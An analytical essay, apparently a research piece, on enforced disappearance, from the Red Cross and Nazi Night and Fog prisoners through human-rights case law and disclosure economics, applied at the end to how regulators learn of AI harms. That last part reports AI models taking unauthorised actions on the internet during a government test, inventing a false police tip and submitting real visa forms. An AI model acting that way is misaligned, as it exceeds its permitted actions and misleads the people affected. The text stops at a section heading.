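Germany had occasionally let delegates into the concentration camps too. They visited some in 1935 and 1938, and saw a group of Dutch hostages at Buchenwald in 1940. In 1944 they reached the gates of several more. Delegates learned little from these visits because they usually met only the camp's officers. On 23 June 1944 Maurice Rossel walked through the Theresienstadt ghetto with an SS escort and, according to the ICRC, had no chance to talk to the Jews who lived there. His report then helped German propaganda. Delegates also went to Dachau that autumn.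 More than 2,200 NN prisoners had arrived there since the summer, according to Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, and lived in separate barracks without mail. A delegate who spoke only to the commandant could learn nothing about these prisoners, even from a few hundred metres away.

### What happened to an inquiry

A family looking for a deported relative could write to its national Red Cross society or to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva. The ICRC passed the question to the German Red Cross, which asked the secret police, who asked the camps. Any answer came back along the same route.

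Everyone in this chain outside Geneva answered to the German state. The German Red Cross (DRK) had a duke as its nominal president, but Fletcher writes that its real head was Ernst Grawitz, the chief medical officer of the SS. The DRK writes in its own history that a law of December 1937 merged its independent associations into a single strict hierarchy to bring it closer to the Nazi state. The ICRC thus had no independent access and was asking the police, through an intermediary the regime controlled, about people the police had taken.

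Some families did get answers. Marcelle Bonnefoy disappeared in France in January 1943, and her sister wrote a long letter to the Red Cross. She learned only that Marcelle was in Ravensbrück, the women's concentration camp north of Berlin. When the cosmetics entrepreneur Elizabeth Arden asked about her sister, whom the Gestapo had arrested in Paris in January 1944, the ICRC mentioned the sister's "Aryan" status in the hope of learning more. Soon afterwards the Germans moved the sister to a much better camp at Vittel in France. In August 1944 the relatives of Marthe Mourbel, a philosophy teacher from Angers who had helped Jewish pupils, heard through the ICRC that she was in good health. She died the following May, a few days after her liberation. When the German Red Cross sent the August report, nobody in Geneva could have checked whether it was true.

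Jewish prisoners were already largely outside this system. On 29 April 1942 the German Red Cross told the ICRC that it would give no information about "non-Aryan" detainees and asked it to stop inquiring. The refusal concerned people deported from the occupied territories because they were Jewish, not resistance suspects, although a Jewish resister could fall under both policies. Fletcher dates a similar announcement, about Jews in the hands of the German police, to August 1941, so the April 1942 letter may have repeated or extended an earlier refusal.

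Officials were to answer inquiries about NN prisoners with the decree's stock reply, and the camps were to conceal even deaths. *Nacht und Nebel* (2003), an official history by France's Direction de la Mémoire, du Patrimoine et des Archives, estimates that Natzweiler registered about 2,500 NN prisoners between June 1943 and August 1944 and that nearly 9 per cent of those there in 1943 died that year. Under the rules, the camp would have told their families nothing.

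The ICRC made its clearest attempt to help NN prisoners on 24 September 1942. Some members thought they could invoke the Tokyo draft on behalf of people deported from France under the decree, so Roland Marti, the chief delegate in Berlin, delivered a note to the German Foreign Ministry. It asked that foreign detainees receive Red Cross visits, letters and parcels, as interned enemy civilians did, and offered the same in return, but the request had no result.

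It is less clear what happened to inquiries about individual NN prisoners. Arolsen Archives does not identify any of the women in its examples as an NN prisoner, so their cases cannot show that a letter to Geneva could get past the decree. *Otages et détenus politiques, 1939-1952* (2006), the ICRC's inventory of its files, lists correspondence with the German Red Cross about hostages and political detainees from June 1942 to October 1944, so the two bodies were still in touch about such prisoners. The file of death notices for deportees starts only on 21 October 1944, which is consistent with the order to conceal deaths but is weak evidence.

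The secrecy did the most practical damage in the parcel scheme. In January 1943 Germany allowed the ICRC to send parcels to foreign detainees if it already knew their names and where they were. This extended Himmler's decision of the previous October to let relatives send food to prisoners who were not under the strictest regime. The ICRC began with about 50 people, who each signed for a parcel, and each signature showed that a named person was alive in a known place. By March 1945 the ICRC had details of about 56,000 deportees.

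Most NN prisoners fell outside the parcel scheme, because a sender needed the prisoner's address and the decree kept it secret. Bakels and other Dutch prisoners at Natzweiler did receive parcels, but evidently from senders who already knew the address. The Red Cross therefore could not use parcels to find out where a prisoner was held.

The Red Cross sent little aid even to the prisoners it could reach. Farré puts the total at about 751,000 parcels for deportees during the war, though the ICRC's web account gives only 122,000 sent to the camps. About 700,000 people were in the camps in early 1945, so even the higher figure is little more than one parcel each. American and British prisoners of war could get four parcels a month.

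### The appeal the ICRC did not make

By the autumn of 1942 the ICRC knew a great deal about what Germany was doing to civilians. Bugnion, a senior ICRC official, said in his 2002 address *Dialogue with the past* that he had no doubt the committee's leaders had learned of the genocide of the Jews by that summer. Fletcher is more cautious about the date because the archives do not settle it, but thinks that Carl Burckhardt, a leading member of the committee, heard of the genocide in August from the Geneva representative of the World Jewish Congress. Marti's note shows that the ICRC knew by September that Germany was deporting resistance suspects from France and cutting them off from their families.

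That summer the ICRC had drafted a public appeal on four subjects: the bombing of civilians; the tightening blockade; the deportation, hostage-taking and massacre of civilians; and the fate of prisoners of war whom the 1929 Convention did not protect. The draft did not mention Jews by name. Its passage on deportation was general enough to cover NN prisoners. According to Arolsen Archives, which cites Favez, 21 of the 23 members supported an appeal. But they disagreed about its form, and on 14 October 1942 the committee decided not to issue it.

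Bugnion reconstructs the committee's reasons for not making an appeal from the members' letters and the minutes. Even the strongest supporters thought an appeal would change nothing. Members also feared for their work with prisoners of war, with some reason. After the raid on Dieppe that August, Germany and Britain were quarrelling over the handcuffing of prisoners, and the committee thought Hitler might repudiate the Geneva Conventions. Members also worried about embarrassing the Swiss government, which did not want to provoke Germany. Philipp Etter, who sat in both that government and the committee, spoke against the appeal and helped to defeat it. Arolsen Archives says instead that the ICRC's president held the members back. Bugnion's account is more convincing because he relies on the minutes.

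Pressure from the Swiss government may not have been decisive, because the ICRC may have needed little persuading. A 2012 study by Isabelle Vonèche Cardia, which the ICRC summarises in a guide to its archives, stresses how similar their views were.

Critics reply that the committee gave up too easily. Favez concluded that it "really should have spoken out" and had never put its full moral authority behind these victims. Sommaruga answered in 1988 that an appeal would probably have done little good and might have made matters worse. But he conceded that the ICRC should perhaps have put more pressure on the Allies, the neutral countries and Germany's weaker partners.

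The ICRC's own record gives each side some support. It appealed publicly against the bombing of civilians in March and May 1940, and again in July and December 1943. The bombing continued, so the members had reason to expect little from public protest. But the appeals also show that the ICRC considered public protest compatible with neutrality and kept protesting even when it was ignored. The danger to prisoners of war was also real, though Germany would have put its own soldiers in Allied camps at risk by ending the arrangement.

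Bugnion thinks the ICRC's timidity in private was more damning than its public silence. Favez had asked why nobody wrote a letter of protest to Hitler or Himmler, or why Huber or Burckhardt did not travel to Berlin. Neither step would have required a treaty or access to a camp, and both would have carried less risk than a public appeal. The ICRC has since accepted much of this criticism. In 2006 its assembly described the wartime organisation as a prisoner of its "traditional procedures" and of an "overly narrow legal framework". Peter Maurer, its president in 2015, said it had treated the Third Reich as a "regular partner" that occasionally broke the law, according to The Jewish Press (2015).

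### What the treaties of 1949 and 1977 changed

Formerly occupied countries wanted the next treaties to protect people like the NN prisoners. *CAB129-33*, a British Cabinet paper, records that they pressed strongly for resistance members to have the full protection of the Conventions at a 1947 conference of government experts in Geneva. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 covers civilians in the hands of an enemy or an occupying power, and several of its articles read like a reversal of the Night and Fog decree.

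Article 49 forbids an occupying power to deport people from occupied territory. Under Article 76, people accused of offences must stay in the occupied country before trial and while serving a sentence. Article 71 requires the occupying power to notify the protecting power of serious charges, and Article 75 generally requires six months between notice of a death sentence and the execution.

The Convention also created the registration that civilians had lacked. Each party must set up an information bureau and report to it anyone held for more than two weeks. The party must then report changes such as transfers, releases, escapes, hospital stays and deaths, according to the German text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1956), East Germany's official gazette. Article 137 obliges the bureau to answer all inquiries about protected persons. The bureau may withhold information that could harm the person or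 his relatives, but not from the central tracing agency. An interned civilian must be allowed to send a card to his family and to that agency within a week of arriving, and to write at least two letters and four cards a month.

Under Article 143, representatives of the protecting powers and of the ICRC may go wherever protected persons are held and interview them without witnesses. A government can prohibit visits only for "imperative military necessity", and only as an exceptional and temporary measure.

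Article 5 makes an exception that lets an occupying power withhold the right to communicate from a suspected spy or saboteur, or anyone else under definite suspicion of hostile activity, if "absolute military security" requires it. Most NN prisoners were suspects of this kind. The exception does not permit a disappearance, because the detainee keeps the right to humane treatment and a fair trial and must regain the other rights as soon as security allows. But the government holding the prisoner decides when security requires cutting off communication, and it could cite the exception in much the same words that Keitel's officials used about pending proceedings.

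Additional Protocol I of 1977 narrowed this gap for the states that joined it. Article 45 restores the right to communicate to people who fought without qualifying as prisoners of war, unless the occupier holds them as spies. Article 32 names "the right of families to know the fate of their relatives" as the principle behind the rules on the missing and the dead. Article 33 requires each side to search for people whom the other reports missing, at the latest once active fighting ends, so under this rule a family in 1942 could still have waited until 1945 for a search to begin.

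Together, these treaties gave the ICRC the rule and the right of access it had lacked, but no way to enter a prison if the government running it refused.

### How much each obstacle mattered

The last months of the war test the legal explanation better than the wording of the treaties does. By then France was free and held German civilians. In January 1945 the French government let ICRC delegates visit them and offered to exchange some for French deportees. On 1 February Germany granted French and Belgian deportees the right to letters and parcels, and Fletcher describes this as an agreement to apply the Tokyo draft. The camps stayed closed to the ICRC even though the deportees now had the rule that Bernadotte and Sommaruga thought decisive.

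A promise of access did not guarantee entry. On 12 March 1945 Burckhardt met Ernst Kaltenbrunner, the head of the Reich Security Main Office, who agreed that the ICRC could take the camp inmates under its protection, but most commandants refused to cooperate. From 22 April delegates worked among prisoners whom the SS was marching out of the camps. In the last days of the war they entered Dachau and Mauthausen, where they prevented some executions and helped arrange the surrender. Friedrich Born, the delegate in Budapest, had done more in 1944. He had no treaty to rely on, but the Hungarian government gave him some latitude, and he set up about 60 homes that sheltered 7,000 to 8,000 Jewish children.

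The ICRC therefore failed mostly because it lacked access, mainly as a result of Germany's refusal. The missing treaty left the ICRC without a firm basis for its demands and gave cautious members a reason not to make them, but it mattered less because Germany was already breaking Article 46 and also broke the prisoner-of-war convention when it suited. Fletcher notes, for instance, that Germany made Polish prisoners work in munitions factories and that the ICRC did not protest.

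Secrecy kept the ICRC from helping individual prisoners, but not from condemning the deportations. In October 1942 it knew enough to condemn them without knowing where each prisoner was. But to send a parcel, ask for a visit or object to an execution, it needed a name, a place and a date, which German officials withheld by hiding what happened to the prisoners.

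## What may be concluded from a refusal to answer

When German officials would not say what had become of a prisoner, the ICRC could only ask again or give up. A court can instead count a refusal against the party that refuses. It can draw an adverse inference, which means treating a party's failure to produce evidence it holds as evidence against that party. Or it can shift the burden of proof, so that once the accuser has made a basic case, the party that holds the evidence must disprove it. Either method lets a monitor reach a finding without independent access, but the monitor may condemn someone who stayed silent because he had no evidence to produce.

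### Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras

The leading example is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Velásquez Rodríguez Case* (1988). On 12 September 1981, three days after Honduras accepted the Court's jurisdiction, heavily armed men in civilian clothes seized Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in Tegucigalpa and drove him away in a car without number plates. The authorities denied holding him. Three writs of habeas corpus, which ask a judge to make the authorities produce a detainee, failed, as did two criminal complaints.

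That October a petition reached the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints and can take states to the Court. The Commission asked Honduras for information several times and received no reply. Under its regulations, if a government did not provide the relevant information in time, the Commission presumed that the petition was true unless other evidence suggested otherwise. It applied this rule in October 1983. The presumption prompted a reply the next month, after two years of silence, but the government said only that it did not know where Velásquez was and that there were rumours he was with guerrillas in El Salvador. The Commission reopened the case, waited for a government inquiry, found its report unconvincing and took the case to the Court in April 1986.

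The seven judges started from the ordinary rule that the accuser must prove the accusation. But the Commission argued that a policy of disappearances is designed to destroy the evidence, so a court that insisted on direct proof could never find that anyone had disappeared. The judges accepted this. They required the Commission to show that Honduran officials had carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, and then to link Velásquez's case to that practice. The Commission could use circumstantial evidence for both, but because the charge was so serious, the evidence still had to establish the truth "in a convincing manner".

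The judges relied on witnesses to establish the practice of disappearances, including a former soldier, two members of the Honduran parliament and several lawyers. Between 100 and 150 people had disappeared from 1981 to 1984. The kidnappers often worked in daylight and drove cars with tinted windows, which required a special official permit. At least once, government agents stopped them, looked at their identification and let them go.

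Officials had also denied knowing about people who were later found in their custody. This was perhaps the most telling evidence, because it let the judges check official denials against cases in which the truth had come out. If officials deny holding someone whether or not they have him, their denial is not evidence of whether they do.

The judges linked Velásquez to the other victims because his case resembled theirs. Officials considered his activities dangerous to national security, as they had with most of the others. Men in plain clothes took him in daylight in a car without plates, and the same denials followed. The only evidence that he had left to join a subversive group was a letter from the mayor of Langue that repeated rumours, and the government did nothing to support it. The judges also found no evidence that ordinary criminals had taken him. Since he had been missing for nearly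 seven years, they presumed he was dead.

The judges turned to the government's silence only after setting out this test. Honduras had offered no documents on the substance of the case. The judges ruled that a state cannot use a lack of evidence as a defence when nobody could obtain that evidence without its cooperation. "The State controls the means to verify acts occurring within its territory," they wrote, and the Commission could investigate in Honduras only if Honduras agreed. They added that the way the government conducted its defence would have been enough to prove many of the allegations, because a court may take silence, or "elusive or ambiguous answers", as an admission unless the record or the law indicates otherwise.

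But the judges did not base their decision on that. They admitted evidence that arrived late, ordered more, and heard three Honduran officers in a closed session. The burden of proof formally stayed with the Commission, which met it with circumstantial evidence, and the judges counted the silence as further support.

The Court therefore relied less on Honduras's silence than on witnesses, who gave it the independent access that the Commission lacked. Gunmen killed three men while the case was under way. José Isaías Vilorio, a policeman whom the Court had summoned to testify on 18 January 1988, died on 5 January, and his killers left the insignia of a guerrilla group on his body. Nine days later, assassins killed Miguel Ángel Pavón, who had testified in September, and Moisés Landaverde. The Court ordered Honduras to protect the remaining witnesses, so their protection depended on the government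 they had testified against.

Under these rules, a court would have found an NN prisoner's case easier to begin, because the officials' stock reply confirmed the arrest. Nobody would have needed to show a pattern of disappearances to connect the prisoner to the state. The judges in the Honduran case described the use of disappearances to spread fear as recent, although Keitel had proposed it in 1941. The two cases are less alike than this shared aim might suggest, because the Honduran authorities hid the event as well as its outcome.

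### Other courts and their starting points

The Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, had adopted a similar rule six years earlier. Uruguay said that Eduardo Bleier, a suspected Communist, had gone into hiding and that the police were looking for him. His daughter replied in February 1979 that she had irrefutable proof of his arrest. According to the Committee's decision, she had met former prisoners from Uruguay in various parts of the world, and many of them spoke of her father and how his jailers had tortured him.

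EHRAC's case summary *Bleier v. Uruguay* reports that the Committee treated the allegations as substantiated because Uruguay supplied no satisfactory evidence or explanation to the contrary. The Committee had witnesses who spoke about Bleier himself, so it did not need to find a national pattern. Even so, it found only "serious reasons to believe" that Uruguay had violated his right to life.

When all or most of what happened is known only to the authorities, as when someone is injured or dies in a police cell, the European Court of Human Rights presumes that the state is responsible unless it can give a convincing explanation. The Court applied this rule in *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), about a taxi driver who died after the police had detained him.

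The presumption is harder to use when the state denies the detention. In *Kurt v. Turkey* (1998), a mother had last seen her son surrounded by soldiers in their village. The Court held Turkey responsible for his unacknowledged detention and for her suffering. It would not find that the soldiers had killed him, because she relied on the circumstances of his detention and a general practice in the region instead of concrete evidence of his death. The Inter-American Court had accepted a similar argument ten years earlier and might well have decided otherwise.

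These courts disagree about how much evidence an accuser must bring, but they all require something beyond the government's silence. Someone outside the government must have seen an arrest, shared a cell or noticed a pattern.

### Making the refusal part of the offence

In all these cases the judges treated silence as evidence of something else, usually a killing. The 2006 International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance made the refusal an element of the offence. Article 2 of the official Chinese text (United Nations, *保护所有人免遭强迫失踪国际公约*, 2006) applies when the authorities either refuse to acknowledge a detention or conceal what became of the person.

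The convention's first alternative covers hiding the event, and the second covers hiding the outcome. A German official who confirmed an arrest but refused to say more would fall under the second. The convention describes the victim's loss of legal protection as a result of these acts, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court requires proof that the perpetrator intended it.

In a murder case without a body, the prosecutor lacks evidence of the very thing the state has concealed. This definition means that a prosecutor who charges an official with enforced disappearance has to show a detention and a refusal or concealment, but not what happened in between. The Chilean and Argentine officers had hoped that hiding the body would remove an element of the crime, and under this charge it no longer does.

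Article 1 of the convention also rules out war, the threat of war, political instability and any other public emergency as a justification, so it does not allow the security exception in the Fourth Geneva Convention. Article 6 excludes superior orders as a defence. It also makes a superior liable if he was in charge, knew of a disappearance or consciously ignored clear signs of one, and did not take reasonable steps to stop it or have it investigated.

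Makiwa (2026), in *Forum and ZLHR Commemorate International Day of the Victims of Enforced Disappearance*, a statement for two Zimbabwean human rights groups, describes a disappearance as a continuing violation that lasts until the person's fate or whereabouts become known. On this view, officials cannot end the violation by waiting. One of the statement's examples is Itai Dzamara, a journalist and democracy activist whom unidentified men took from a barber's shop in Harare on 9 March 2015. More than eleven years later, his family does not know what happened to him.

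The convention came into force in December 2010, but it binds only the states that join it. JURIST's *A quiet twilight* (2026) counts 78. The convention's committee can demand that a government start searching for someone immediately. GICJ's *International Day of the Victims of Enforced Disappearances* reports that by March 2026 the committee had registered more than 2,000 of these urgent actions and closed 546.

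The committee can also ask the UN Secretary-General to refer a country to the General Assembly, as it did with Mexico in April 2026. According to JusticeInfo's *The disappeared who will never be forgotten*, the committee had "substantiated information" that public officials had taken part in disappearances or acquiesced in them, though it did not find a federal policy of disappearances. The Assembly can discuss the matter and offer Mexico support, but it cannot search Mexican police stations.

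### How many cases stay open

These rules do not appear to have put enough pressure on governments to make them answer more often. Weaver's *Who Shall Bear This Burden?* (2025) cites 47,774 unresolved cases in at least 97 states, a figure from the *2023 WGEID Report to HRC* (2023) by the UN Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances. The Working Group (2025) reported 49,664 such cases in 100 states as of 2 May 2025.

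These totals are a poor measure of how common disappearances are, but they show how slowly governments explain them. In the year to May 2025 the Working Group sent governments 1,278 new cases and clarified 233, compared with 199 the year before. At that rate it would need more than two centuries to clear the list even if nobody else disappeared. For Argentina, which has been a democracy since 1983, it clarified three cases and still had 3,059 open.

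Most of the answers came from sources other than governments. The Working Group clarified 171 of the 233 cases this way and 62 with information from the state. Like the ICRC in 1942, it needs a government's consent to visit. It repeated its requests to China, Iran, Russia and ten other states during the year. South Korea had agreed to a visit, but the Working Group had to call it off because the UN was short of money.

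The official list is also far from complete. Weaver cites estimates of 102,000 disappearances in Syria alone between 2011 and 2021, about twice the Working Group's worldwide total.

Proceedings are also slow. The family of Manfredo Velásquez waited almost seven years for a judgment that could not send anyone to prison. The adverse inference it allowed would not hold in a criminal trial, where the accused has a right to silence, so a prosecutor still needs evidence about a particular officer. Weaver concludes that international bodies have had very little success getting states to investigate or prosecute, and that impunity remains the norm in almost every country that practises disappearance. The Human Rights Committee issued 44 rulings against Algeria over disappearances between 1992 and 2002, but the Working Group still had more than 3,300 Algerian cases open in 2025.

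Weaver proposes shifting the burden much more widely. An international court or committee would first ask whether a state has systematically failed to investigate disappearances and prosecute those responsible. If so, the court would presume the state responsible for every disappearance that anyone brought to the court's attention. A complainant would need to offer only minimal evidence that a disappearance had occurred. The state could rebut the presumption only by carrying out an adequate and effective investigation. UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report on particular subjects or countries, would help make the workload manageable.

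The proposal has a practical advantage over the test in the Honduran case, because outsiders can see a failure to investigate in closed files and dismissed complaints. A court could therefore establish it without the kind of witness whom gunmen killed in 1988.

Weaver admits that the rule is deliberately overinclusive. In a country where criminal gangs also abduct people, a court would hold the state responsible for some disappearances that involved no officials. He accepts this because he wants to put as much pressure as possible on the state's reputation. But that pressure depends on people believing the court's findings, and they may believe them less if it condemns the state in every case. Reputational pressure also does little against governments that don't care what foreign judges think. The rule is easier to defend as a way to force investigations than to establish who did what.

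### Why silence can give the sender away

Economists have studied the same problem in markets where a seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who cannot lie may be unable to hide anything by keeping quiet.

Suppose that a sender knows how much harm an act has caused, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a monitor does not. All levels of harm are equally likely. The sender can prove the true figure or say nothing, and wants the monitor's estimate to be as low as possible. If the monitor assumes that a silent sender has caused average harm, its estimate will be 0.5. Any sender whose true figure is below 0.5 will then do better by proving it. The senders who stay silent are now those between 0.5 and 1, whose average is 0.75, so a sensible monitor raises its estimate to 0.75. This gives senders between 0.5 and 0.75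 a reason to speak too, which raises the average of the silent group again. The process continues until only a sender whose harm is 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling, and at the end of it the monitor knows how much harm each sender has caused.

This gives the judges in the Honduran case a reason beyond fairness for treating silence as they did. If a government certainly has the facts and could clear itself by producing them, its silence is good evidence that the facts are unfavorable to it.

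Unravelling needs three conditions, and the Night and Fog decree met only one of them well. The German state as a whole knew what had happened to its prisoners. But it did not want relatives to think that all was well, since Keitel was trying to frighten them. Unravelling starts when senders with good news disclose it, which the decree forbade. Officials gave everyone the same reply, so neither the wife of a healthy prisoner nor the widow of a dead one could tell from it whether her husband was alive. Silence is equally uninformative from any organisation that refuses on principle to discuss individual cases.

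The other condition is that the sender cannot lie, but Honduran officials could and did. A monitor can overcome this problem only by insisting on evidence that is hard to fake, such as the signed receipts for Red Cross parcels, rather than assurances like the German Red Cross's statement that Marthe Mourbel was in good health.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, changed one assumption by allowing that a company's manager might not have received any news that investors would want to know. If investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no news or is hiding bad news, unravelling stops partway.

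Suppose that the sender has no evidence with probability *q*, and cannot prove that it has none. Otherwise it has proof of the true harm, which again lies anywhere between 0 and 1. A sender with proof will disclose harm up to some threshold *t* and stay silent above it.

The monitor then faces a mixture of silent senders. A share *q* of all senders have no evidence, and their average harm is ½. A share (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*) are hiding something between *t* and 1, and their average harm is (1 + *t*)/2. The monitor's best estimate is the weighted average:

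estimate after silence = [*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)]

A sender whose harm is exactly *t* gains nothing by speaking and loses nothing by staying silent, so for that sender the estimate must equal *t*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(1 − *q*)*t*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = 1/(1 + √*q*). The chance that a silent sender is hiding something also has a simple form, 1 − √*q*.

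| Chance that the sender has no evidence (*q*) | Threshold for silence (*t*) | Share of known outcomes the sender conceals | Chance that a silent sender is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | Nobody with harm below 1 stays silent |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 49% | 5% |

A known arrest belongs near the top of the table, because police who admit that they took a man away can hardly claim not to know whether he is alive. When *q* is 0, the threshold is 1, and a monitor can treat silence as the worst case. It should do so with some care, because even a small *q* lowers the threshold sharply. If one sender in a hundred really has no evidence, the other ninety-nine can pretend to have none either and conceal the worst 9 per cent of outcomes.

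The value of *q* also depends on whom the monitor asks. The German Justice Ministry did not always know where its defendants were, so an official there who said he could not help might have been telling the truth, while the Gestapo could not truthfully have said this. The Inter-American Court avoided this difficulty by treating the state as a single party that controls all the evidence on its territory, so a government cannot create doubt by sending inquiries to an office that knows nothing.

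Presuming the worst will still sometimes be wrong about an individual. Weaver cites an Inter-American Court finding that 65 to 75 per cent of the people whom the Peruvian authorities made disappear from 1988 to 1993 were killed. A court that presumed death in every case would have been wrong about at least a quarter of them.

The lower half of the table applies if nobody outside knows whether anything happened. With *q* at 0.5, a sender with evidence conceals every outcome above 0.59. The concealed outcomes average 0.79, but the monitor's estimate is only 0.59 because some silent senders know nothing. With *q* at 0.9, the monitor's estimate after silence is 0.51, barely above the 0.5 it would have assumed without asking, yet a sender with evidence can conceal nearly all of the worse half of outcomes. If the monitor punished every silent sender in this case, about nineteen in twenty of those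 punished would have hidden nothing.

Leaving aside any legal duty to report, an AI developer that reports no incidents in a given month would be in roughly this position. It may have found nothing because its logs did not record the harm, or it may be withholding what it found.

There is a third possibility, which the equation leaves out: perhaps there was no harm at all. The model gives a sender without evidence an average harm of ½, which suits a developer with poor logs but not one that had an uneventful month. If *q* stands instead for the chance that nothing happened, and the harm in that case is 0, the same reasoning gives

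(1 − *q*)*t*² − 2*t* + (1 − *q*) = 0

The threshold is now about 0.27 when *q* is 0.5 and about 0.05 when *q* is 0.9. If nine months in ten are harmless, a developer can conceal 95 per cent of incidents, including minor ones, and a rational monitor will still put the expected harm at only 0.05. Hiding an event therefore protects the sender far better than hiding the outcome of an event that everyone knows about.

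In the model, burden shifting also hurts senders who have no evidence. A court can announce beforehand that it will treat silence as a harm of 1, whatever the odds. Every sender that can prove a lower figure will then do so, and only the worst case will stay hidden. But the court will also judge senders without evidence at 1, when their true average is ½. This happens to one sender in a hundred if *q* is 0.01, which may be tolerable, but to nine in ten if *q* is 0.9.

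This is a good reason for the order the judges followed in the Honduran case. The Commission first established a practice and linked Velásquez to it, which showed that the state very probably knew what had happened to him. His government's silence didn't mean much until then. Weaver would ask for less proof about the individual and so would accept a higher *q*. He answers the unfairness by saying that a state without evidence can look for it. That is reasonable for a government with a police force, and it shows that *q* is partly a matter of choice, which the equation misses. A sender that expects someone to seize its files may prefer not to keep any, but it gains nothing by destroying them if a court treats silence as the worst case.

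### Whether people are suspicious enough

All of this assumes that the monitor reasons correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do. Their participants played a simple game for cash in which a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. They also asked senders how they thought receivers would act, and receivers what they believed about the information senders had withheld.

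Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Withholding bad news therefore made sense, because enough receivers gave senders the benefit of the doubt.

Suppose the model is changed so that the sender certainly has the facts (*q* is 0), but a fraction *n* of the audience always assumes that silence means an average outcome. If the sender cares about the average estimate across the whole audience, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *n*). The worst fifth of outcomes stays hidden when a quarter of the audience makes this assumption, and the worst third when half does. The public can then remain partly unsure what followed a known arrest, even though everyone knows that the police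 have the answer.

Judges and regulators may be warier than people playing a game for money, and they can write their suspicion into a rule, as the Inter-American Commission did. According to a VoxEU column on this research, policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". But the finding about feedback is less encouraging for monitors, because receivers need to learn repeatedly what silent senders were hiding before they can judge the next silence properly. The judges in the Honduran case had some of this feedback, because a few missing people had reappeared in the custody of officials who had denied holding them. A regulator that never finds out what a company left unreported has none.

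## Which AI harms can be known without the developer

Whether a regulator can discover harm that a company didn't report depends on who besides the developer can see it. Deployment harm is damage that an AI system does in use, or during testing if the effects reach the outside world. Some of this harm leaves victims with ample proof, but some appears only in a company's logs.

| What outsiders can see | What only the developer's records show | What stays hidden | Example |
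|---|---|---|---|
| The damage and its source | Whether the same thing has happened elsewhere | At most the outcome | Unauthorised actions by a Claude model during a British government test |
| The damage but not its source | That an AI system was involved, or what part it played | The event behind a visible result | A false tip to the Philadelphia police |
| Single cases | How many there are | The scale | Suicidal conversations with ChatGPT |
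| Nothing that anyone notices | That anything happened | The event and its outcome | Break-ins at companies during tests of Claude and Gemini |

### Outsiders who see the damage and its source

The outsider who knows about a harm is most often a user. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot can see it, knows whose product it is and can keep a copy, so the company can't hide the event from that person. It can still refuse to say how many other people got the same answer, or what it did about any complaint.

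An official tester can be in the same position. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cybersecurity testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models it was testing to stay off the internet.

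Because the institute ran the test, it had its own record of what happened. Anthropic replied that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, so in this case the developer was asking the monitor for information rather than the reverse. The institute's access is fully independent but covers only its own tests. It cannot see what the same model does in Anthropic's offices or on a customer's computer. Its researchers also could not yet say whether or when the model had registered that its actions were real.

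### Damage with no visible source

The Philadelphia police had a false tip from an AI model in their system for almost twelve weeks without knowing that a model had written it. The tip, submitted through the department's website for unsolved murders at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, claimed that the sender had seen a person who matched a description near the scene. It went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made it up while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

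Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though the delay was 81 days, closer to three months. For the first 72 days Anthropic did not know about the tip either, so it was withholding something it knew only during the last nine.

The US State Department was in a similar position with twenty visa applications. According to Hoefer (*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026), Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026), one application dates from May and nineteen from August. All were incomplete,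 and the department processed none of them. It said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first arrived.

Neither episode did much damage, but both show that an outsider can have the evidence without knowing what it is evidence of. A vague tip or a half-finished form looks like the junk that any public website receives. If a detective had followed up the tip, an innocent person might have come under suspicion, and the police would still have had no reason to think an AI model was involved. The relatives of an NN prisoner knew about the arrest but not what followed, while the police in Philadelphia had the result but did not know about the act that produced it.

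The same gap matters far more when someone has died. Families and state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over deaths and delusions that they allege the chatbot contributed to. A coroner can record a suicide without learning that the person had been talking to a chatbot. Relatives who can open the person's phone or account may find the conversation, so the company does not always have the only copy.

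But the text is only part of the record. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* concedes that the company sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because its classifier, a program that sorts messages by risk, had underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI also said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. A mother who finds a terrible answer in her son's chat history cannot tell whether the classifier rated his message as harmless, or rated it as dangerous and the system answered anyway. A court might well judge those two failures differently.

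The hardest question is what the person would have done without the chatbot, and even a complete log of what it wrote would not settle that.

### Harms that show only in counts

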